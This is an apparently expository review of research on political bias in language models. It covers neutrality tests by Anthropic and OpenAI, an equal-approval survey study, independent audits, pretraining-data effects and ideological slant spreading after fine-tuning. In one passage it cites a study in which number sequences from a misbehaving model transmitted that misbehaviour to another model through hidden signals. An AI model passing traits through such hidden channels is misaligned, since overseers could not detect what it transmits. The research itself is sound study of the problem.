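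Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of political neutrality that uses 1,350 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair address the same topic from opposing political sides. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, assessments of evidence and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three measures. The main one, even-handedness, compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two answers. The other two are whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refuses the request.

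The grader assigns each pair a probability, and Anthropic counts the pair as even-handed if that probability is above 0.5. A score of 95 per cent therefore means that 95 in every 100 pairs were above 0.5. A pair at 0.51 counts as much as a pair at 1.

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent, Grok in 34 and Llama in 31. Anthropic first gave Sonnet's figure as 28 and corrected it eleven days later. These figures are hard to interpret, since a user who wants a persuasive essay may not want it repeatedly interrupted by opposing views. Llama refused the most requests, at 9 per cent, while Opus refused 5 per cent, Sonnet 3 per cent and Grok almost none.

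The comparison between companies is rough because Anthropic ran Claude with its app's system prompt, which includes instructions to be balanced on political topics, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results. The lack of one may therefore explain part of GPT-5's deficit of five or six points, although Gemini also ran without one and came first.

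Anthropic also checked whether another grader would agree. GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 92 per cent of cases, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. High agreement is weaker evidence of reliable grading when most pairs pass, because two graders who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree 82 per cent of the time. Two models trained on similar text could also agree because they overlook the same things.

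The graders' verdicts differed most on Llama. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only observed that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, or in which one side got a noticeably more persuasive answer. Claude marked both kinds as failures. Claude's standard seems better here, but Llama's score of 66 per cent depends on it.

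Later Claude models have scored about the same or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, gives 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5, or about 23 failures instead of 69 in a set of 1,350 pairs. The gain came from requests for humorous stories with a political point and requests to convince the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent.

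Recent Claude models fail so rarely that the test can barely distinguish between them. Anthropic notes that the test deals mainly with American politics, gives every topic equal weight regardless of how much voters care about it, and examines one reply to one short request. It would therefore miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

### Companies marking their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic each designed their own test, set its standard of fairness and used one of their own models as the main grader. Both companies also had reasons to want good scores. Fortune (2025) points out that Anthropic published its results a few months after the White House's order on neutral AI, and that David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, had publicly accused the company of pushing liberal ideology.

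Anthropic's test shows little sign of being rigged. Two rivals' models scored higher than its own, and the company released the requests and the grader's instructions so that others could repeat the test. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* calls the companies' evaluations proprietary and opaque, a description that fits OpenAI's better than Anthropic's.

It is a more serious problem that the same company sets the target for training and for testing. Anthropic has trained Claude since early 2024 on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. There is nothing wrong with training a model to be fair. But a high score then mostly confirms that Claude meets Anthropic's idea of fairness, and conservatives and liberals may have a different one. Neither company reports whether people on each side think the answers are fair. (Independent audits, which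 the next section covers, sometimes do ask them.)

### Maximum equal approval

Stray's test asks people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view. He wants as many of them as possible to say yes, with the same percentage on both sides, and calls this maximum equal approval. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, which he wrote with colleagues in 2026, defines this standard mathematically and tests it.

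Take a question x and a possible answer y. Let s₁(x, y) be the approval that the answer gets from people on one side of the issue, from 0 to 1, and let s₂(x, y) be its approval from people on the other side. Some answers are wasteful, because a different answer would please one side more and the other side at least as much. The answers that remain once we discard the wasteful ones form the Pareto frontier, P(x). On the frontier, the only way to gain approval from one side is to lose some from the other. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two scores:

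y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and a model could give any of four answers. The scores here are invented.

| Answer | Supporters of a rise (s₁) | Opponents (s₂) | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | No |
| Argues for a rise | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
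| Argues against a rise | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Gives each side a paragraph | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 | Yes |

The refusal has the smallest gap, so it would rank first if only balance counted. But both sides prefer any of the other three answers to it, even the one that argues against their own position, so the refusal is not on the frontier. The two-paragraph answer ranks first because it has the smallest gap of the answers on the frontier.

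If a model could produce every possible answer, there would normally be exactly one winning pair of scores. Small changes of wording can shift approval slightly, so the frontier should be close to a continuous curve. It runs from answers one side prefers to answers the other side prefers, and somewhere in between it crosses the line where s₁ equals s₂. It can't cross twice, because if two answers were both on that line, the one with lower approval wouldn't be on the frontier.

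A real study can test only a few answers, so the way it measures balance may affect which one it selects. Suppose one answer scores 0.60 with one side and 0.62 with the other, while a second answer scores 0.80 and 0.61. Both are on the frontier. Minimising the gap selects the first, although the second scores 0.20 higher with one side and only 0.01 lower with the other. The researchers also considered maximising the lower of the two scores, which would select the second answer. In their data, the choice between the rules made little difference.

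### How 7,434 people rated the answers

The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans are divided over values. For each issue, they picked a standard survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and sorted people into sides by their answers. This is more precise than sorting people by party, because opinions on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, were only weakly related to whether people were otherwise liberal or conservative.

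To get realistic requests, the researchers took ten Reddit posts on each issue, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. They collected eight answers to each post, 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three on instruction, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. Each participant rated one answer on each of four issues by agreeing or disagreeing with seven statements about it. The researchers released the resulting 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

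The table gives the average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
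| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On average, the default answers of every model except Grok leaned liberal. GPT's leaned furthest, with a gap of 0.12, but that gap fell to 0.01 when the researchers told it to give each side a paragraph. This instruction about format removed nearly all of the effect that any slant in GPT had on average approval.

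Grok's results show why balance isn't enough. Its average gap was as small as the balanced answers' gap, but its answers reached the frontier on only 5 per cent of the issues, because other answers nearly always pleased people more. Slants in opposite directions also cancel out in its average. Its answers did better with liberals on abortion and affirmative action, and with conservatives on deportation and transgender athletes.

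The balanced answers were on the frontier for 85 per cent of issues and won outright on 60 per cent, while no other type of answer won more than 15 per cent. Each side's approval of a balanced answer was less than 10 per cent below its approval of an answer that simply agreed with it. When the researchers asked people whether an answer was fair, rather than whether they approved of it, the gap was 2 per cent or less. A company could probably offer a balanced model without driving away many partisans.

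Some topics did worse than that average. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent when the answer included the other side, and on cutting police budgets, liberals' approval fell by 14 per cent. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there are "not two sides of this coin". Approval also dropped when the Reddit post was charged, consistent with OpenAI's finding that models do worse on such questions. Even for the successful answers, average approval on either side rarely rose above 0.70, slightly below "agree".

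### Objections to judging by approval

People can approve of an answer that is wrong. The participants read one answer and gave their opinion of it, so a false claim that both sides liked would not have lowered their approval. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* partly addresses this by arguing that people will object to misleading arguments from their opponents and to weak ones for their own side, so an answer that both sides approve of should contain the strongest honest case for each. This is plausible for errors that help one side, because the other side has a motive to notice them, but it doesn't help with errors that both sides share. The paper leaves the effect on accuracy to future work.

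Equal approval also rewards the side that is harder to please. Suppose that opponents of a higher minimum wage distrust AI and mark every answer down by 0.10. The balanced answer in the example above would then score 0.70 among supporters and 0.56 among opponents. A fifth answer, tilted towards the opponents, scores 0.62 and 0.60 after the same deduction. It wins because its gap is smaller, even though views on wages are unchanged. Without the distrust, it would have scored 0.62 and 0.70 and lost to the balanced answer. The study's participants don't seem to have had such one-sided distrust, since both sides rated the balanced answers similarly. But if developers trained models on approval, an organised group could learn to withhold it.

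Somebody also has to choose the issues and decide who counts as a side. Two sides are too few for many disputes, but an answer that included every position would be too long to be practical. The researchers suggest a rule: if k positions are included for a population of n people, every like-minded group of at least n/k people should have a position that represents it. With 1,000 people and four positions, this covers any like-minded group of at least 250. Because the rule depends on the size of each group, the developer doesn't have to judge which positions are reasonable. But somebody still has to choose k, and a group of 50 in the same population is guaranteed a position only if k is at least 20. Somebody also has to decide whether the population is a country, a language community or the model's users.

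Critics of formal equality also object that if one side has much more power than the other, treating them alike may preserve the imbalance. The researchers answer that their method already helps small groups, because a side's approval counts equally however few people belong to it. They add that favouring one side would drive the other to a different source of information, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. These replies are reasonable if the goal is a widely trusted chatbot, but weaker if the goal is justice between the two sides. The researchers concede that equal approval may not always be the right measure.

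### What each test would miss

The four tests look for different faults, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Test | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Political quiz | A side the model takes when it has to choose | One-sided answers to ordinary questions |
| OpenAI's graded questions | Opinions, omissions and escalation in a single answer | Better essays for one side than for the other |
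| Anthropic's paired requests | Unequal help for opposing users | Errors that appear equally in both answers, and slant over a long conversation |
| Maximum equal approval | Answers that one side finds unfair | Errors that both sides like, and the views of anyone outside the chosen sides |

A model could write equally good essays for both American parties but name the same party whenever a user insists on a one-word answer. It would do well on almost all of Anthropic's pairs, and its two-paragraph answers could win equal approval. Anthropic's set includes some requests for the model's opinion, and OpenAI's test penalises opinions that a model voices as its own, so either test could detect the preference, but only if a question happened to lead the model to state it.

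A quiz that forces a model to choose an answer 62 times is a poor guide to how the model treats people in general, but forced choices are the right test for a model that people will use to choose between two candidates. The tester would need to vary the wording and the order of the options, as Debevc and colleagues did, and count how often the model picks each side instead of measuring its distance from a supposedly neutral centre.

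## How far do today's models lean, and where does the lean come from?

Most independent tests find that popular language models lean left, at least by American standards, but their results differ on how far. In June 2026, the Washington Post found that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in four out of five answers. Later that summer, a team in Sweden found that OpenAI's model wrote balanced text more often than any of the five rivals they tested.

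### Three audits

The audit with the most human judges is a 2025 study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford, who put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the anonymised answers in pairs and made 180,126 judgements of their slant.

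*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. The hostile media effect might have explained the result if only Republicans had seen a slant, but Democrats have no obvious motive to imagine one in their own favour.

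One of the questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness" and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, participants saw less slant, rated the answers better and trusted them more.

The Washington Post sorted the answers of six models by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7. Half the answers from Arya, which the right-wing social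 network Gab says it built on "Christian values and conservative principles", contained only left-leaning arguments.

The Swedish audit, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), was much larger. Before the September 2026 parliamentary election, the researchers collected 107 policy proposals, 97 of them from online questionnaires that match voters with parties. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, press releases and letters, and worded each request in three ways (neutral, in favour of the proposal and against it). Across six models, this came to 148,302 requests, all in Swedish. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts, and the researchers scored them from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against).

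The researchers compared the texts the models wrote from neutral prompts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party and the country's largest. But the differences in how close the models were to each party were not statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that no model clearly preferred a party.

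Grok's answers differed from those of the other five models on migration, crime and gender. They were more favourable to requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, averaging +1.22 compared with −0.03 for the others. They were less favourable to introducing a third legal gender, averaging −0.46 compared with +0.83. Grok's answers were also more favourable to deporting people for minor offences and to life sentences for teenagers.

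The table compares the four developers with results in all three audits. The last column counts an issue if at least half of the model's texts on it were balanced or ambivalent.

| Developer | Slant seen by Americans, 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments, Washington Post | Issues with mostly balanced texts, Sweden (of 107) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Furthest left | 80% | 77 |
| xAI (Grok) | Second furthest left | 40% | 9 |
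| DeepSeek | Not clearly different from neutral | 70% | 11 |
| Google | Not clearly different from neutral | 7% | 43 |

### Why the audits disagree

The Post told the models to answer at a ninth-grade level in no more than 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side. A critic who reran the test on GPT-5.5 got a similar result with the Post's instructions. Without the word limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62 per cent, and without any of the instructions it fell to 34 per cent.

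Some of the Post's questions also treated a position that few conservatives hold as the right-wing one. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. The critic then kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. On those questions, GPT-5.5's share fell to 16 per cent, and Claude's fell to zero from 38 per cent in the rerun under the Post's instructions.

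An answer that mentions both sides can still favour one of them. AI graders using stricter scoring judged that 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions, and 30 per cent of Claude's, favoured the left at least somewhat. The Post therefore seems to have exaggerated how often models leave out conservative arguments, but it was probably right about the direction of the lean.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports a similar effect of format. The model it tested gave neutral answers to all 84 open prompts, and the paper suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of quizzes that force a choice. Although a forced choice can explain why a lean becomes visible, it doesn't explain why the lean is so often to the left.

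The Swedish audit has the opposite weakness, because its method tends to place models in the middle. Across the 107 issues, whenever most of a model's texts on a neutrally worded proposal took the same side, they supported the proposal. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, but also +0.79 on repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act and +0.54 on banning burqas in public. Few people with settled opinions would support all three. The wording may have encouraged this, since the audit's example of a neutral request is for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". Some of the proposals are left-wing and others right-wing, so a model that tends to favour whatever is proposed will look moderate.

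The measure of distance from the parties has another problem. The researchers coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would score zero throughout, so it would be 1 away from a party wherever the party held a mild view and 2 away wherever it held a strong one. The model would therefore come out closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics. The comparison between models is more reliable, because all six received the same requests, but it still rests on one AI classifier, which the researchers had not finished checking against human coders.

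The audits also measure lean against the politics of different countries. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar study in the United States, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The same answers could count as left-wing in the United States and moderate in Sweden. For example, the Post treated GPT-5.5's support for a single-payer health system as left-leaning, but publicly funded health care is the status quo in Sweden.

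A model's lean can also change over time. xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived left lean in 2025, but by 2026 Grok's average approval was almost the same on both sides in the ratings behind *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted.

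### Who built the model, and in what language people ask

The left-right scale is poor at describing how models from different countries differ. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models by asking them to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages, with plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." The researchers then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person.

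Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Russian models were relatively favourable to supporters of Russia and of nationalisation. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. American models answering in English were more favourable than Chinese models answering in Chinese to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

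Models from the same country differed too. Among the American models, Google's was the most favourable to progressive figures, while xAI's leaned towards national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were closer to xAI's than to Google's. This is surprising because American participants a few months later thought OpenAI's models leaned furthest left and Google's leaned left the least. A model may show different leanings when it describes a politician than when it answers a question about gun control.

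Each model graded its own descriptions, which is a weakness of this design. If a Chinese model rates a neutral paragraph about a dissident as negative, its score will be low even though the paragraph was fair. Buyl and colleagues, who published the study in npj Artificial Intelligence in 2026, also say they didn't try to identify causes. They found that a model's slant varies with its maker's region, which could reflect deliberate choices, legal pressure or the text available to each company. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter given how many people will use the models.

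*Clash of Languages* (November 2026) covers 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, such as one model writing about immigration in Thai, the model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral. A simple classifier, trained to separate the passages in favour from those against, then placed the neutral ones on a scale between them. The average position of the neutral passages is the model's neutral point for that topic and language.

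Language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation in these neutral points, topic for 26 per cent and the choice of model for 12 per cent. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language was simply more left-wing or right-wing than another. Language mattered most on democracy and gender and least on renewable energy. The models also shifted in similar ways, so the average of ten models partly predicted the eleventh.

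The systematic part, however, was only 12 per cent of the variation. The other 88 per cent came from differences between the ten neutral passages on the same topic in the same language, each of which answered a differently worded request. Asking for a news article instead of an editorial, or about the cost of health care instead of its quality, could move a model further than switching to another language. Translation could also account for some of the language effect, because the researchers' short phrases came out differently in different languages. Replacing one word with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model.

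These results don't contradict Buyl and colleagues, because each neutral point is relative to the model's own two sides. If a model writes glowing praise of a government when asked for praise but only timid complaints when asked for criticism, a passage halfway between them would favour the government, but the method would score it as centred. The method can therefore miss the kind of difference that Buyl and colleagues found between Chinese and American models.

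A second test in *Clash of Languages* compared how well the models argued each side. An AI judge found 14.5 per cent of the pairs of arguments uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. Every model gave more help to the side in favour far more often than to the side against. On those three topics, "in favour" meant supporting gender policies, migration flows and environmental policies, so the result looks like a left lean. But some of it may reflect a general tendency to argue more readily for a proposal than against it.

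### Pretraining text

Researchers can rarely inspect the text used to train a commercial model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three families of models whose training text is public. They had two other language models sort samples of it into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents. Most of the text had nothing to do with politics. In the main pretraining collection for OLMo 3, an open model, 3.8 per cent of the documents leaned left and 2.2 per cent leaned right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, and the ratio in the pretraining text ranged from 1.7 to 2.6 to 1. The sorting may have understated the imbalance, because it missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones when tested on news articles that people had labelled.

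The researchers then compared the text's stance with the models' stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the models already matched the text before fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the two are associated, but not that the text caused the models' stance. Eight issues are few, and the text collections were so similar in stance that the study can't show whether a different collection would have given a model a different stance.

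An experiment on Chinese state media comes closer to showing causation. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues first searched a large public training collection for text that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64 per cent of the collection's Chinese-language portion. The share rose as high as 24 per cent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The text comes from other sources as well as official websites. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) quotes an explanation that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts "until it looks like part of the broader information environment".

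The team then further pretrained Llama-2-13b, an open model, on such documents. After as few as 6,400 of them, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80 per cent of the time when questioned in Chinese. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. Because the researchers changed the training text themselves, the experiment shows that pretraining text can cause a political slant. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, since documents concentrated at the end of training may have more influence than the same documents scattered among billions of others.

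For commercial models, the evidence about where the lean comes from is correlational. Nine people compared models' answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to the Chinese government in 75 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in a country's main language were more favourable to its government where the press was less free. State media in the training text would explain this pattern, but so might other differences between languages.

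Some developers filter their training data to reduce this risk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its pretraining text, arguing that Russian law suppresses the opposing views that would otherwise appear online. Without the filter, the model would have picked up the censor's slant, but filtering required the developers to decide which Russian text was propaganda.

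### Fine-tuning and human ratings

Some studies compare a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with the fine-tuned version of the same model. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) sums up earlier studies as finding that the fine-tuned versions lean further left. That suggests fine-tuning adds to the slant, but the comparison doesn't show which part of fine-tuning is responsible. Part of the gap may also come from the test, because base models haven't been trained to answer questions, and a model that answers almost at random scores near the centre. Fine-tuning could make an existing lean easier to measure without making it stronger.

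Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than 6 to 1 in the sample conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 3, and by about 4.5 to 1 in its preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones. Political documents were rarer in both datasets than in OLMo's pretraining text, but the ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents were much higher. Yet the model's stances mostly carried over from the base model, so fine-tuning didn't create them from nothing.

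Human ratings are a plausible source of slant, but there is little direct evidence for this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of ratings of the kind developers use to tune models. They found that raters were often inconsistent, and that this skewed the results in a particular direction. When they left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A developer's choice of raters can therefore change what a model learns to avoid. But the raters were judging harm in general, and the study doesn't show that they moved any model to the left. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise calls raters' working conditions a "plausible and testable" source of distortion.

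### Which explanation fits best

The simplest explanation is that developers build their own politics into their models, and it fits some differences between companies. Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights in the Post's test, which matches Elon Musk's public stance. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, says that Grok's texts show more of Musk's values than the other models' texts do. The explanation works less well for why most models lean in the same direction. In the Post's test, DeepSeek's Chinese model and Gab's conservative one both leaned left, and it's hard to believe that Gab wanted that.

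A shared cause is more likely, and the mix of written sources is a good candidate. Developers draw on much of the same web text, and some train on the output of other companies' models. The Decoder suggests this as a reason for Grok's left-leaning answers. A shared mix of sources would also explain why a company that wants a conservative model can still get a left-leaning one, and why Ceron and colleagues found slant before fine-tuning. However, the Chinese experiment shows only that text can shift a model's view of one government. No experiment cited here shows as directly that web text produces the American left lean.

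The third explanation is that the lean is a by-product of training models to be accurate and harmless. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, who found that training for truthfulness strengthened left-leaning tendencies in larger models. An accurate model will look partisan where one side denies well-established facts, as some American conservatives do on climate change. But accuracy can't settle a question of value, such as whether the state should execute murderers.

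A preference for harmlessness could influence how models answer value questions, if they learn to prefer the answer that sounds kinder. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed OLMo models through each stage of training. In one version, a preference for harmless options appeared abruptly when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse chat answers. Another version went through the same stages, but its pairs compared the quality of reasoning, and it didn't acquire the preference. This suggests that the content of the preference data matters, though the study didn't measure political slant.

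*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that training a model to be harmless and honest inevitably makes it lean left. The audits count against that. Gemini presented both sides in nearly all of its answers to the Post, and there is no sign that Google gave up accuracy or harmlessness to achieve this. Instructions for balance also removed most of the perceived slant in GPT's answers. Models may lean left by default, but developers can reduce the lean.

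The evidence best fits a combination of causes. The written sources probably explain much of why models lean the same way, fine-tuning may strengthen the lean, and the developer's choices determine how much of it reaches users. Researchers could test this more clearly by pretraining two models on text that differs only in its political balance, then fine-tuning them identically. If this explanation is right, most of today's models fail neutrality of treatment to some degree even though nobody set out to build a left-wing model. But a developer who has measured the lean and knows how to reduce it is making a choice by leaving it in place.

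## What does fine-tuning on one ideology do to the rest of a model's behaviour?

A developer can also give a model a slant on purpose, by fine-tuning it on answers that take one side. The slant may then appear in the model's answers on subjects the training answers never mentioned. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, call this ideological generalisation. They fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on measured, defensible answers about subjects such as taxation, and the copies' answers about crime, the environment and education moved in the same political direction.

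### Training on taxes, testing on prisons

The researchers wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the optimal tax base. A Claude model answered each question three times: from a right-leaning school of economics, from a left-leaning one, and as a balanced textbook would. The right-leaning answer on the tax base was that taxes on capital and corporate profits discourage investment. The left-leaning answer was that wealth is concentrated at the top and that well-designed taxes can reach it. The researchers instructed Claude to write dry academic prose and to avoid political parties, politicians, culture-war topics and moralising.

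Each set of 200 answers then served as training data for a separate copy of GPT-4.1. The training data contained only the questions and answers, without the instructions that had produced the slant.

Some of the other datasets covered more everyday topics. One pair contained answers to 100 questions about musical taste, which favoured country music in the right-coded version and pop, indie and hip-hop in the left-coded one. Another group covered 62 practical questions about business and finance, such as whether a company should issue bonds or borrow from a bank. A further set had about 50 answers in the style of a human resources consultant who tends to attribute workplace problems to systemic causes. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check.

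The researchers used Claude to write the answers because taking them from a different family of models made it less likely that GPT-4.1 was picking up hidden signals instead of responding to the content. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how number sequences written by a misbehaving model made another model misbehave, even when the sequences contained no numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

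The test questions covered ten topics on which people's politics often show, including criminal justice, health and moral reasoning. They also covered eight everyday topics, such as food. Control questions asked, for example, whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. GPT-4.1 itself rated every answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 100 (strongly left-leaning), and the researchers divided the ratings by 100.

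### Breadth and amplification

Let s(p, m) be the average score of model m's answers to question p. The shift on that question is

Δ(p) = s(p, fine-tuned) − s(p, original)

A negative shift is a move to the right. The shift for a topic is the average of Δ(p) over its questions, and breadth is the range of topics on which this average differs significantly from zero.

Amplification is how much more fine-tuning shifts a model than putting training examples in its prompt does. To measure it, the researchers put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt and told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, "not just economics". They measured the prompted model's shift in the same way and subtracted it from the fine-tuned model's shift.

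On criminal justice, the original model averaged about 0.65. Training it on right-leaning economics moved its answers far to the right, by −0.31 to about 0.34. When the model only saw the same material as examples in its prompt, its answers moved slightly to the left, by +0.11 to about 0.76. The amplification is the difference between these shifts, −0.31 − 0.11 = −0.42.

With the left-leaning data, by contrast, fine-tuning shifted the criminal justice answers by +0.18 and prompting by +0.19, so the amplification was about zero. Over all ten topics, the left-leaning model moved by an average of 0.20 after fine-tuning and 0.15 after prompting. The right-leaning model moved by about 0.20 after fine-tuning but only 0.01 after prompting. Amplification therefore occurred mostly with right-leaning data. Graham and colleagues observe that the gap between fine-tuning and prompting is largest where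 fine-tuning produces answers that safety training would normally suppress. The comparison is also not quite equal, because fine-tuning used up to 200 examples four times each, while prompting used five examples.

### How far the slant spread

In the main comparison, fine-tuning on right-leaning economics lowered GPT-4.1's average score from about 0.58 to about 0.39 (a shift of −0.186), and fine-tuning on left-leaning economics raised it to about 0.75 (+0.168). Each copy moved in the expected direction on all ten topics. Answers on the everyday topics mostly shifted the same way, usually by less, and answers to the control questions barely changed.

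The table gives these shifts and scores for extreme answers, from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme). The shifts for music and balanced economics come from a separate set of runs, in which the two slanted economics models shifted by −0.20 and +0.20.

| Training data | Average shift | Extremity, right-wing prompts | Extremity, left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
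| Right-leaning economics | −0.186 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.168 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Right-leaning business advice | −0.135 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Left-leaning business advice | +0.131 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Human resources advice | +0.152 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Right-coded musical taste | −0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-coded musical taste | +0.15 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

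Fine-tuning on the business and human resources data shifted the model 73 to 90 per cent as much as fine-tuning on the corresponding economics data did. These datasets were slanted, as Claude wrote the business answers from either a market-oriented or a progressive perspective. A balanced version of the same advice shifted the model by only −0.01. Companies that fine-tune a model on their own documents are at risk if those documents consistently take one side, which a human resources department might do without thinking of it as politics.

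The effect also doesn't depend on AI-written text. Questions and answers published by conservative and free-market think tanks shifted the model by −0.07, and material from progressive ones shifted it by +0.11. But those texts were openly political, and some of the left-leaning ones overlapped with the test topics.

GPT-4.1 was scoring copies of itself, so its scores might be biased. Three other models rescored the answers, and their scores agreed almost completely on the direction of the shifts but differed on the size. GPT-4o's scores showed a larger shift on the left (0.24 against 0.14), while Claude Sonnet 5's showed a larger one on the right (0.21 against 0.15). The evidence therefore shows that the slant spreads in both directions, but not which direction is stronger.

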